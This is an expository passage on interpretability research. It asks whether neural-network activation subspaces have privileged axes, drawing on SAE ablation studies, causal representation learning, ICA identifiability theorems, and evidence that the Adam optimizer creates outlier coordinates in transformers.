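A more direct test takes one SAE feature at a time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt on which a feature is active, they followed three steps:

1. Rebuild the activation with the SAE, run the rest of the model, and record the logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token.
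2. Do the same with that feature's coefficient set to zero.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second.

Zeroing a feature always moves the activation along the feature's decoder direction, but the later layers can turn that movement into different logit changes on different prompts. If the feature had one stable row in an effect matrix with tokens as columns, all its logit changes would point the same way and differ only in size. Hoang and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes, which would then be 1. They also looked for weaker patterns, such as changes that lie along one line but point in both directions, form a few clusters, or lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

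They chose one group of features for their role in changing a city's country in RAVEL. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these features had at least eight usable prompts, and only 25 of those had a single consistent direction of effect. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the features had some weaker low-dimensional structure. Features in another group were active on nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word that had followed an earlier pattern. Of 239 selections across tasks and SAEs, three had a single direction.

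Removing nine of the second group's features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that assigns labels to random words. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. So a set of axes can be important even though almost none of them has a fixed effect on the output.

The evidence covers one layer of one model and at most 64 prompts per feature, and many features fitted none of the patterns. It also depends on treating tokens as the outputs. Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. If the only output were the logit of whichever word the model should copy, the same feature might have a very consistent effect.

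### Choosing the outputs chooses the axes

This dependence on the outputs is the main objection to the whole criterion. Suppose a plane has coordinates *z*₁ and *z*₂, and two outputs depend on them as

$$y_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad y_2 = z_1 - z_2.$$

Moving along either original axis changes both outputs. Moving along (½, ½) changes only *y*₁, and moving along (½, −½) changes only *y*₂, so the criterion prefers the diagonal axes. But we could also describe the same behaviour by the sum and difference of the outputs, which are 2*z*₁ and 2*z*₂, and then the criterion would prefer the original axes.

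| Direction moved | Change in *y*₁ | Change in *y*₂ | Change in *y*₁ + *y*₂ | Change in *y*₁ − *y*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, −½) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last two columns, the original axes are the separable ones, although the network and its behavior haven't changed.

If *k* independent outputs depend linearly on a *k*-dimensional subspace, some basis always makes the effect matrix diagonal. The columns of the inverse of the map from coordinates to outputs form such a basis. For any basis, some linear redescription of the outputs also makes the matrix diagonal. A diagonal matrix in this setting is therefore no evidence that the axes are special, because the axes that produce it depend on the choice of outputs.

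One reply is that the task determines the outputs. RAVEL includes questions about countries and continents because people care about those facts, and nobody asks for the sum of two answers. This is a good reason to want axes for countries and continents, especially for steering the model, but a weaker reason to think the network itself divides the subspace that way. The timezone labels show how the wording of an answer can make one attribute part of another.

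The reply is stronger when the processing is nonlinear. Suppose instead that *y*₁ = max(0, *z*₁) and *y*₂ = max(0, *z*₂), as if each coordinate fed its own neuron. Every linear combination of these outputs, including their sum and difference, has no interaction between *z*₁ and *z*₂, meaning that the effect of changing one coordinate does not depend on the value of the other. Recombining the outputs linearly therefore can't hide the original axes.

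In diagonal coordinates *u* and *v*, where *z*₁ = *u* + *v* and *z*₂ = *u* − *v*, raising *u* from 0 to 1 increases the sum of the outputs by 2 when *v* is 0 but only by 1 when *v* is 1. The diagonal axes therefore interact, and we can reject them without deciding whether to measure the two outputs or their sum and difference.

This doesn't work for every nonlinear function. For example, *z*₁² + *z*₂² equals 2*u*² + 2*v*², so *z*₁ and *z*₂ don't interact, and neither do *u* and *v*. A nonlinear transformation of the outputs can also create or remove interactions. And the true variables may themselves interact, as they do in any network that computes "*p* and *q*".

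Swapping coordinates also can't determine an axis exactly when the only nonlinearity is the threshold for a final yes-or-no answer. In the "*p* and *q*" network from the first section, rotating the axis for *p* by 3 degrees one way or 6 degrees the other still gives the predicted answer for every possible swap of that coordinate. Recording the number before the threshold would reveal the rotation.

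A third reply is to use many tasks. Suppose three tasks depend only on *z*₁ and three others only on *z*₂. Moving along any direction other than the two original axes then changes all six. No basis of the plane would divide six arbitrary tasks this cleanly, so finding one that did would be informative. The anchors assumed by Saulus and colleagues, which each connect to only one factor, serve a similar purpose. Someone could still favour different axes by mixing the six outputs, but this would combine separate tasks artificially. RAVEL's six city attributes are a limited example of this approach, and the pairs that don't separate suggest that natural tasks may overlap too much to divide the subspace completely.

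### Theorems about single-variable interventions

Causal representation learning assumes that hidden variables *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, which may cause one another, generate the data through an unknown invertible function *x* = *f*(*z*), and it aims to recover those variables from *x*. Observing *x* under one set of conditions is not enough when *f* can be nonlinear, so the theorems use several datasets. In each dataset, an intervention has changed how one hidden variable gets its value, while *f* and the other causal mechanisms stay the same.

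An intervention is perfect if it cuts the variable off from its causes, and imperfect if some of their influence remains. Suppose a perfect intervention gives *z*ᵢ a new distribution p̃ᵢ. Comparing the density of the data before and after gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x)}{p_{\text{before}}(x)} = \frac{\tilde p_i(z_i)}{p_i(z_i \mid \text{causes of } z_i)}.$$

The intervention does not change the terms for *f* or for the other variables, so they cancel. If *z*ᵢ has no causes among the hidden variables, the ratio depends only on *z*ᵢ, and we can estimate the ratio from *x* without knowing *f*. The intervention therefore picks out a single axis, which no joint swap can do.

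In *Causal Component Analysis*, Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) assume that the researcher knows the causal graph and which variable each intervention targets. They prove that one perfect intervention per variable, plus data from before any intervention, identifies every variable up to an invertible change of its own scale. With imperfect interventions, each recovered variable may also mix in its direct and indirect causes.

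Liang and colleagues require each intervention to change the distribution enough that the slope of the log density differs before and after almost everywhere. Their counterexample has two independent variables and three datasets. One dataset has no intervention, and each of the other two has an intervention on one variable. The joint distribution is flat on the same square in all three. Twisting the points inside the square around its centre mixes the variables but leaves all three distributions unchanged, so we can't detect the mixing from the data.

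von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption that the graph and the targets are known. For two variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough, along with the original data and a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences between the distributions. For any number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The result is unique up to the scale of each variable and any reordering that fits the causal graph. The researcher still has to know how many variables there are.

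These theorems assume that every intervention acts on one of the true variables, which limits their use in a search for axes. In a neural network, a researcher can set the coordinate along any direction equally easily. Someone who randomises *z*₁ + *z*₂ while holding *z*₁ − *z*₂ fixed has intervened on one coordinate of the diagonal basis. If they treated that as a single-variable intervention and applied the theorem, they would get back the diagonal axes only because they had chosen to intervene along one of them.

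The interventions therefore have to come from outside the subspace, most obviously from changes to the input. A researcher could compare sentences with copies that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. If the network stores grammatical number along one axis of the subspace, the activations in each pair differ only along that axis. Such pairs carry more information than two unmatched datasets, but von Kügelgen and colleagues note that they are harder to obtain.

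How well input pairs work depends on whether the attributes can vary separately. In the equality task from the first section, the objects are random vectors, so we can change whether the left pair matches without touching the right pair. In the multiple-choice questions, we can similarly change the answer's position and keep its letter. But no city is just like Paris except for being in Japan, and replacing Paris with Tokyo changes all six attributes in RAVEL. An edit that changes country and language together behaves like an intervention on two variables, or on one variable that causes the other, and the theorems for single-variable interventions don't directly apply to it.

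An attribute of the input also may not be a variable the network uses. The theorems assume that the observed data is an invertible function of a known number of hidden variables, but a subspace may respond to properties nobody listed, or superpose more of them than it has dimensions. Even a perfectly controlled pair shows only where the network's activations differ. In the thought experiment from Sutter and colleagues, sentences that differ only in the subject's gender would identify the gender neuron's axis exactly, but swapping values along that axis would change nothing because the neuron has no outgoing connections. Testing whether the network uses an axis therefore requires intervening on that axis alone, in addition to comparing pairs.

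## What activation statistics can identify in theory

Researchers can also get evidence by recording the activations in the subspace on many ordinary inputs and studying how the resulting points are distributed. This requires no list of outputs or edited inputs. Rotating the axes doesn't move the points, but it changes the distribution of each coordinate and can make independent coordinates dependent. If only one set of axes gives independent coordinates, the distribution of the points determines that set. Independent component analysis (ICA) rests on theorems about when this happens.

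### Round clouds and square ones

Means and covariances aren't enough to find the axes. A researcher can always shift the cloud so that its mean is zero and stretch it so that its variance is 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) points out that whitening reduces any invertible linear mixture of independent variables to a rotation. But rotating a whitened cloud doesn't change its mean or covariances, so finding the rotation requires some other property of the cloud.

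A Gaussian cloud has no such property. After whitening, two independent Gaussian coordinates have the joint density

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Any rotation gives two new coordinates that are again independent and Gaussian, so even unlimited data would not reveal the original axes.

Two independent coordinates that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the first coordinate can reach 1.41, but only at a corner of the square, where the second coordinate must be 0. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they depend on each other. The coordinates are independent only when the axes are parallel to the sides of the square.

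Factor analysis, an older statistical method that explains many observed variables by a few hidden factors, has the same rotation problem. Its usual model is

$$X = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon,$$

where η holds independent Gaussian factors, ε is noise, and the loadings Λ describe how strongly each factor affects each observed variable. The covariance of *X* contains the loadings only through ΛΛᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate the factors. Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, describe what this does to Bayesian estimates. Successive samples of Λ drift from one rotation to another, so their average is not a usable estimate of the loadings.

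Poworoznek and colleagues first apply varimax, a criterion Kaiser published in 1958. Varimax chooses the rotation that makes the squared loadings of each factor vary as much as possible, which tends to give every factor a few large loadings and many small ones. It does not determine the order or signs of the factors, so the researchers then fix these by matching each sample to a reference.

Varimax looks for a rotation in which a few loadings are large and most are small. ICA looks for a similar pattern, or another departure from the Gaussian shape, in the values of the hidden variables across the data. In the Gaussian factor model, every rotation fits the data equally well, so the varimax solution is a convention that makes the loadings easier to read, whereas in ICA the data can rule out the other rotations.

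### The identifiability theorem

The basic ICA model is *x* = *As*. The vector *s* holds *k* hidden sources, and *A* is a *k* × *k* mixing matrix. The columns of *A* are the writing directions of the sources, and the rows of its inverse are the reading directions, so *A* determines both. Comon proved the main theorem in 1994. As Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state it, the assumptions are:

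1. The observations are exactly *As*, and *A* is invertible.
2. The sources are independent of one another.
3. No source is constant.

The distribution of *x* then determines *A*, up to the order, scale and sign of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

The theorem depends on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published in the early 1950s. They showed that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

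To see how this fixes the axes, suppose that two different sets of axes both give independent coordinates after whitening. If the first set gives the sources *s*, the second gives *y* = *Qs*, where *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If *Q* does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, some source has a nonzero weight in two of the new coordinates, so it must be Gaussian. The rows of weights for these two coordinates are perpendicular, so the products of their matching entries add up to zero. A single nonzero product can't add up to zero, so the two coordinates must share a second source, which must also be Gaussian. This contradicts the assumption that at most one source is Gaussian.

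Comon's theorem makes candidate axes easier to check. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) explains that, under the theorem's assumptions, whitened coordinates that are independent in pairs are also independent as a group, which isn't true of variables in general. So if every pair is independent, the axes are correct up to order and sign.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* gives a more geometric proof for smooth densities. The log density of independent sources is a sum of functions, each of a single source, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal on the true axes. At a point where the diagonal entries all differ, no other set of perpendicular axes makes the matrix diagonal. For whitened Gaussian sources, every diagonal entry is −1 at every point, so the matrix stays diagonal under any rotation.

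When several sources are Gaussian, the columns of *A* that belong to the non-Gaussian sources are still unique up to order and scale, and only the Gaussian part can rotate. An eight-dimensional subspace with three sparse sources and five Gaussian ones would therefore have three identifiable directions, with none in the remaining five dimensions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* also proves a version of this result that allows added Gaussian noise with any covariance, provided that no source contains an independent Gaussian part, since that part could equally well belong to the noise.

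The strongest assumption is that independent sources exist. For most distributions, no rotation makes the coordinates independent, but an ICA algorithm still returns the least dependent set it can find. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* applies the theorem to embeddings of trained networks by assuming that the embeddings are linear mixtures of independent concepts. Many of the concepts people want to find are not independent. For example, a city's country and its language are strongly dependent.

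### Kurtosis and L1 cost in a small example

An algorithm that searches for independent axes needs a number to optimise. One common choice is excess kurtosis, which for a variable *y* with mean zero is

$$\operatorname{kurt}(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y^4]}{\mathbb{E}[y^2]^2} - 3.$$

It is zero for a Gaussian. Mixtures of many independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, which suggests looking for directions where the excess kurtosis is far from zero. For independent sources with variance 1 and a direction *w* of unit length,

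$$\operatorname{kurt}(w^\top s) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\operatorname{kurt}(s_j).$$

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* uses this formula to prove that the absolute value is largest exactly along the axes of the sources with the largest absolute kurtosis, unless all the sources have zero kurtosis. An algorithm can find the remaining axes by repeating the search in the perpendicular directions.

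Suppose that two independent sources are each 0 with probability 0.9, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. Let *p* = 0.1 be the probability that a source is active. Its variance and its fourth moment are both *p*, so its excess kurtosis is *p*/*p*² − 3 = 1/*p* − 3 = 7. Along an axis at angle θ to the first source, the excess kurtosis is

$$(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)\left(\frac{1}{p} - 3\right).$$

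We can compare this with the expected L1 cost, the average sum of the absolute coordinates, which is the sparsity penalty in a standard SAE. Any two perpendicular axes reconstruct the points exactly, so the penalty is the only part of the loss that depends on the rotation. With probability 0.18, exactly one source is active and the cost is cos θ + sin θ. With probability 0.01, both are active and the cost is 2 cos θ, for angles up to 45 degrees. The expected cost is therefore

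$$0.18\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) + 0.02\cos\theta.$$

| Angle from the true axes | Excess kurtosis | Expected L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7.00 | 0.200 |
| 15° | 6.13 | 0.240 |
| 30° | 4.38 | 0.263 |
| 45° | 3.50 | 0.269 |

Here, the true axes have the highest kurtosis and give the sparsest description of the data. When only one source is active, they need one nonzero coordinate to describe the point, while any rotated axes need two.

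The two measures don't always agree. At *p* = 1/3, the factor 1/*p* − 3 is zero, so the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle. Each source takes only three values and so isn't Gaussian, which means Comon's theorem still applies, but an algorithm based on kurtosis can't find the axes. Minimizing the L1 cost does find them, since the cost is 0.67 on the true axes and 0.79 at 45 degrees. Once *p* exceeds about 0.59, however, the L1 cost is lower at 45 degrees than on the true axes, because both sources are active together so often that describing the pair with one number lowers the cost. The absolute kurtosis still peaks on the true axes. A low L1 cost therefore identifies independent sources only if they are sparse enough.

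*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* shows that excess kurtosis can be a misleading measure of heavy tails, although people often describe it as one. The three-valued source above never exceeds 1 in absolute value, yet its excess kurtosis grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Conversely, a uniform distribution mixed with 0.1% of a Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but its excess kurtosis is about −1 because the extreme values are too rare to outweigh the flat centre.

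### More directions than dimensions

If a subspace holds features in superposition, it has more sources than dimensions. The mixing matrix then has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. This case is called overcomplete ICA.

The distribution of *x* still determines all the directions if no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal showed that if one source may be Gaussian, a *k*-dimensional subspace can have at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 identifiable directions, for almost every choice of directions. This number is 28 for eight dimensions and 32,640 for the 256-dimensional BERT subspace from the first section. In both cases, adding one more direction makes them unidentifiable.

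Their example of a failure uses a plane with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the third source is Gaussian. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be independent non-Gaussian variables, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be independent standard Gaussians. The point (*s*₁ + *r*₁ + *r*₂, *s*₂ + 2*r*₂) then has two descriptions:

| Description | Source on (1, 0) | Source on (0, 1) | Third direction | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
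| A | *s*₁ | *s*₂ − *r*₁ + *r*₂ | (1, 1) | *r*₁ + *r*₂ |
| B | *s*₁ + *r*₁ | *s*₂ | (1, 2) | *r*₂ |

The three sources are independent in both descriptions, because *r*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₂ − *r*₁ are independent Gaussians. The data therefore can't be used to determine whether the third direction is (1, 1) or (1, 2). Moving some Gaussian variation from one source to another can change that direction.

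Wang and Seigal note that the values of the sources are not identifiable even when the directions are. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (1, 1) could mean that only the third source is 1 or that only the first two are. Deciding how strongly each feature is present on a particular input requires another assumption, usually that few features are active at once.

That assumption can also lead to directions that match no single source. Suppose we describe the two sparse sources from the worked example with a dictionary of four directions, the true axes and the two diagonals. When both sources are active, one coefficient of 1.41 along a diagonal replaces two coefficients of 1, which lowers the expected L1 penalty from 0.200 to 0.194. An SAE with spare dictionary entries could therefore lower its loss by using them for pairs of sources.

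### What the 2026 result for sparse autoencoders proves

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which an SAE is nearly identifiable, meaning that two training runs on unlimited data must give almost the same directions and coefficients, up to order and sign. The definition does not mention true features, because researchers have no access to those in a real network.

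Stable directions are provably not enough to determine which features are active. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and two more directions between them in the same plane. Either pair can describe any point in the plane with at most two nonzero coefficients. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary, reconstruct every activation equally well and be equally sparse, yet activate different features.

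Their positive theorem compares two SAEs that have equally large dictionaries and activate at most *k* directions per input. Both must meet these conditions:

1. The active directions are not redundant. If we take all the directions that are active on either of two inputs, any combination of them satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for some δ below 1, where *D* is the dictionary and *z* holds the coefficients. A small δ means that the directions are nearly perpendicular.

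2. The combinations vary. For each direction, some two inputs have that direction and no other in common. For any two directions, some input activates the first, another activates the second, and these inputs have no active directions in common.
3. The coefficients vary. Whenever a particular set of *k* directions is active, the coefficients range over a region with *k*-dimensional volume.
4. The reconstruction error is below a fixed bound on every input.
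5. The activations are bounded, and the coefficients are the best possible ones for the active directions.

The two SAEs then have the same directions and coefficients, up to order and sign, except for differences that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

In a geometric picture of the proof, the *k* directions active on an input span a flat *k*-dimensional patch of activation space. Because the coefficients fill this patch and the error is small, the second SAE must have a patch in almost the same place. The axes within one patch could still rotate freely. But when two patches share exactly one direction, they intersect in a line, and that line must have nearly the same position in both SAEs. Repeating this for every direction fixes the whole dictionary. Unlike in ICA, the coefficients do not have to be independent, because the varied combinations of active directions make the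 dictionary identifiable.

After the paper was accepted, the team began checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and found that the original condition 3 was too weak. It guaranteed varied coefficients among inputs that activate the same directions in the first SAE, but the proof needs enough variation among the subset of those inputs that also activate one common set of directions in the second SAE. The revised condition guarantees this.

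SAEs trained on real activations are far from meeting condition 4. With *k* = 40 and activations of unit length, the bound in the proof allows an error of at most about 0.01. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M with these settings had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that such SAEs agree, and only repeated training runs can show how much they do.

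### Dependent components

Independent subspace analysis relaxes the assumption that all sources are independent. It groups them into blocks that are independent of one another, while the variables inside a block may depend on each other in any way. Let *s*_B be the variables in one block and *A*_B the matching columns of the mixing matrix. For any invertible matrix *M*,

$$A_B\,s_B = (A_B M^{-1})(M s_B).$$

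The new variables *Ms*_B are still independent of the other blocks, so both descriptions fit the data equally well. If the data has no Gaussian part and no block can be split into smaller independent blocks, the blocks are unique up to order, but the axes within each block are not determined.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call this weaker standard block-level identifiability and say it is often more realistic than identifying every component. Their definition also covers nonlinear models, where the contents of a block are determined only up to an invertible function. Swapping a whole subspace leaves the same ambiguity.

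A small change to the worked example shows why dependence matters. Suppose the two sources are always active on the same inputs, with probability 0.1, but their signs are still independent. Each source on its own has the same distribution as before, but the points now lie at the origin and the four corners (±1, ±1).

| | Original axes | Diagonal axes |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis, independent sources | 7 | 3.5 |
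| Excess kurtosis, sources active together | 7 | 17 |
| Expected L1 cost, independent sources | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Expected L1 cost, sources active together | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both measures now select the diagonals, where only one coordinate is nonzero at a time. Neither pair of axes has independent coordinates, because activity in one coordinate implies activity in the other on the original axes and implies that the other is zero on the diagonals. ICA theory therefore gives no reason to choose either pair. Choosing the diagonals because they are sparser requires an additional assumption about what features are like.

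High kurtosis doesn't even guarantee that some axes stand out. If a round Gaussian cloud replaces the four corners and is again present on only 10% of inputs, the excess kurtosis is 27 in every direction, so the distribution is strongly non-Gaussian but has no preferred axes. Activations spread evenly around a circle have no preferred axes either. The useful evidence from measuring kurtosis in a network is therefore how much it changes with direction.

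### Sources of the data and units of the network

Even when all their assumptions hold, these theorems identify sources of the activation distribution, which need not be the units the network computes with. Standard ICA and SAE training use the activations but no information about how later layers process them.

The network from the previous section, with outputs max(0, *z*₁) and max(0, *z*₂), processes *z*₁ and *z*₂ separately. If the independent sparse variables in a dataset are *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂, ICA would correctly identify the diagonal axes as the sources of that dataset. On another dataset, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and sparse, it would find the original axes. The weights are the same in both cases, so the change in axes comes entirely from the inputs.

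Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. The limit seen with the city attributes in RAVEL also applies to training on pairs of inputs. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, an SAE trained on those pairs can't identify them separately. A network could still have separate mechanisms for the two.

There is some reason to expect the sources and the units to match. During training, a network may learn to process independent sources separately because that helps it predict. The theorems neither assume nor prove this hypothesis. A direct test would be to choose the axes from activation statistics alone and then intervene on them one at a time.

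## Sparsity and heavy tails measured in trained networks

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This was surprising because the architecture hardly distinguishes one coordinate of the stream from another. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another. If we rotate the stream by *R* and replace each reading matrix *W* with *WR*ᵀ and each writing matrix *V* with *RV*, the network computes the same function. Only layer normalization breaks this symmetry, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each one by its own learned scale.

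In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

They also measured kurtosis across the 1,280 coordinates of each activation vector, then averaged the results over many tokens. The kurtosis in the previous section is for one coordinate over many inputs. Their measure also doesn't subtract 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 instead of 0.

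A random direction in a high-dimensional space has coordinates that look like independent draws from a Gaussian, and so does a sum of such directions. If features pointed in random directions, the kurtosis of the activation coordinates should be about 3. A much higher value indicates a privileged basis, which may come from the training procedure as well as the architecture. A value of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because the features' own activations could be Gaussian. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

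Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all rotations alike, but the outliers remained. They also rotated a trained model's weights to test whether it depended on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates, and the loss barely changed.

Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the coordinates in which the layers compute. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, while the heavy tails appeared in the layers' coordinates. When every read and write had a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished from the layers' coordinates too. Both models performed as well as the original, so the privileged basis wasn't necessary for the transformer's performance. By elimination, the team provisionally attributed the privileged basis to the optimizer, Adam.

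### How Adam can favour some axes

Adam gives every weight its own step size. For each weight, it keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and another, *v*, of the squared gradient. After correcting both averages for starting at zero, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. A weight whose gradients are consistently small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are consistently large.

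Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights against the gradient, which it estimates from a batch of data. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that SGD has no preferred coordinates. Rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way, so each step rotates too, and training follows the same path in the new coordinates. If the random starting weights have no preferred directions either, every rotated version of the trained network is as likely as the original.

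Adam breaks this symmetry by squaring each coordinate of the gradient separately. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 1. On the first step, *m*/√*v* equals 1 for both, so, ignoring the minus sign in the update, Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates 2.83 and −1.41. Adam now moves along (1, −1) in the new coordinates, which is (1.41, 0) in the old ones. SGD moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

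*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) works out which changes of coordinates affect which optimizers. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs doesn't affect Adam, because it squares each gradient coordinate separately and squaring removes the sign. A general rotation does affect it. So Adam can favour a set of axes while leaving their order and signs arbitrary, as ICA does.

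For an update that depends only on the current gradient matrix *G*, respecting every rotation *Q* means that replacing *G* with *GQ* turns the update into the old update times *Q*. Singh shows that this happens exactly when the update has the form

$$H(GG^{\top})\,G,$$

where *H* is any matrix that depends only on *GG*ᵀ. This product is the same for *G* and *GQ*. Ordinary gradient descent has this form, and so does the basic update of Muon, a newer optimizer that sets all the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to 1.

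Singh tested this in attention heads, where the scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both leaves the scores unchanged. He trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The networks in each pair initially computed the same function but had differently rotated weights. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the weight products differed by 56%. With SGD, or with a version of Adam that uses one step size for all weights, the rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair.

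The experiment concerns coordinates inside attention heads rather than outliers in the residual stream, but the same symmetry argument applies. The result shows that the coordinates Adam uses can affect which solution training finds, not only how the network represents it. The argument doesn't explain why Adam would produce a few very large coordinates instead of some other pattern.

### Rotating the optimizer's coordinates

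Changing the optimizer gives more direct evidence about the outliers. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed OrthoAdam to train as quickly as Adam without producing outliers. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, calculates Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. OrthoAdam still scales each coordinate separately, but these coordinates no longer match the network's.

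The optimizer comparison used a GPT-2 model with about 130 million parameters, trained on web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

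Both SGD runs were eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. In the largest experiment, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average kurtosis across layers fell from 351.9 to 3.0 for tokens after the first. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3, so removing the outliers did not hurt performance.

That experiment also changed the architecture. It used a single scale for all coordinates in the normalization layers and modified the softmax, which divides up an attention head's attention, so that a head could attend to nothing. In the 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis with OrthoAdam rose from 3.0 to 188.4 when Kaul and colleagues restored ordinary layer normalization, and to 323.0 when they restored only the ordinary softmax.

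The softmax seems to matter mostly for the first token, which often receives a large share of attention. In a 60-million-parameter model with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 77.9 to 10.6, but only from 313.8 to 260.8 on the first.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that both the optimizer and the architecture affect kurtosis. Their version of kurtosis compares the coordinates' typical sizes over many inputs and has a minimum of 1, when all the sizes are equal. In a 125-million-parameter model, it was 61.4 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 5.1 with SOAP, which applies Adam in a rotated basis learned from the gradients. Perplexity also improved with SOAP, from 15.40 to 14.80. Keeping AdamW but replacing the standard layers with a design that has no ordinary normalization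 layers reduced the kurtosis to 12.0.

Adam's usual coordinates can still be useful for training. Maes and colleagues found that randomly rotating all the weights together slowed Adam's training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16%. Rotating only the weights that lead to the same output neuron didn't slow training, and rotations based on the gradient matrices sped it up. So OrthoAdam's results don't show that every rotation of Adam's coordinates avoids slowing training.

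*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) did not find a large effect of the optimizer when it compared Adam and Muon for distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and almost the same on the other two. If the models already had outliers before distillation, a relatively short run with Muon might not remove them, because nothing in SGD or Muon acts to undo an existing privileged basis.

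### What a heavy-tailed coordinate is evidence of

These experiments make it likely that many outlier coordinates reflect the coordinates in which the optimizer worked. Kaul and colleagues go further and suggest that the outliers don't represent any meaningful feature of the input, partly because they appear in the same coordinates whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus, however, mention early evidence that SAE features line up with outlier coordinates. This could mean that the network uses those coordinates for real features, or that the SAE uses some of its directions to describe the outliers.

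High kurtosis across coordinates also doesn't imply the kind of sparsity that ICA needs. Suppose an activation vector has 1,280 independent Gaussian coordinates, all with variance 1, and the first has mean 20 while the rest have mean 0. The kurtosis across the coordinates of a typical vector is then about 75. But across inputs, the first coordinate is still Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is zero. The dataset is a spherical Gaussian centered away from the origin, so ICA can't identify any axis in it.

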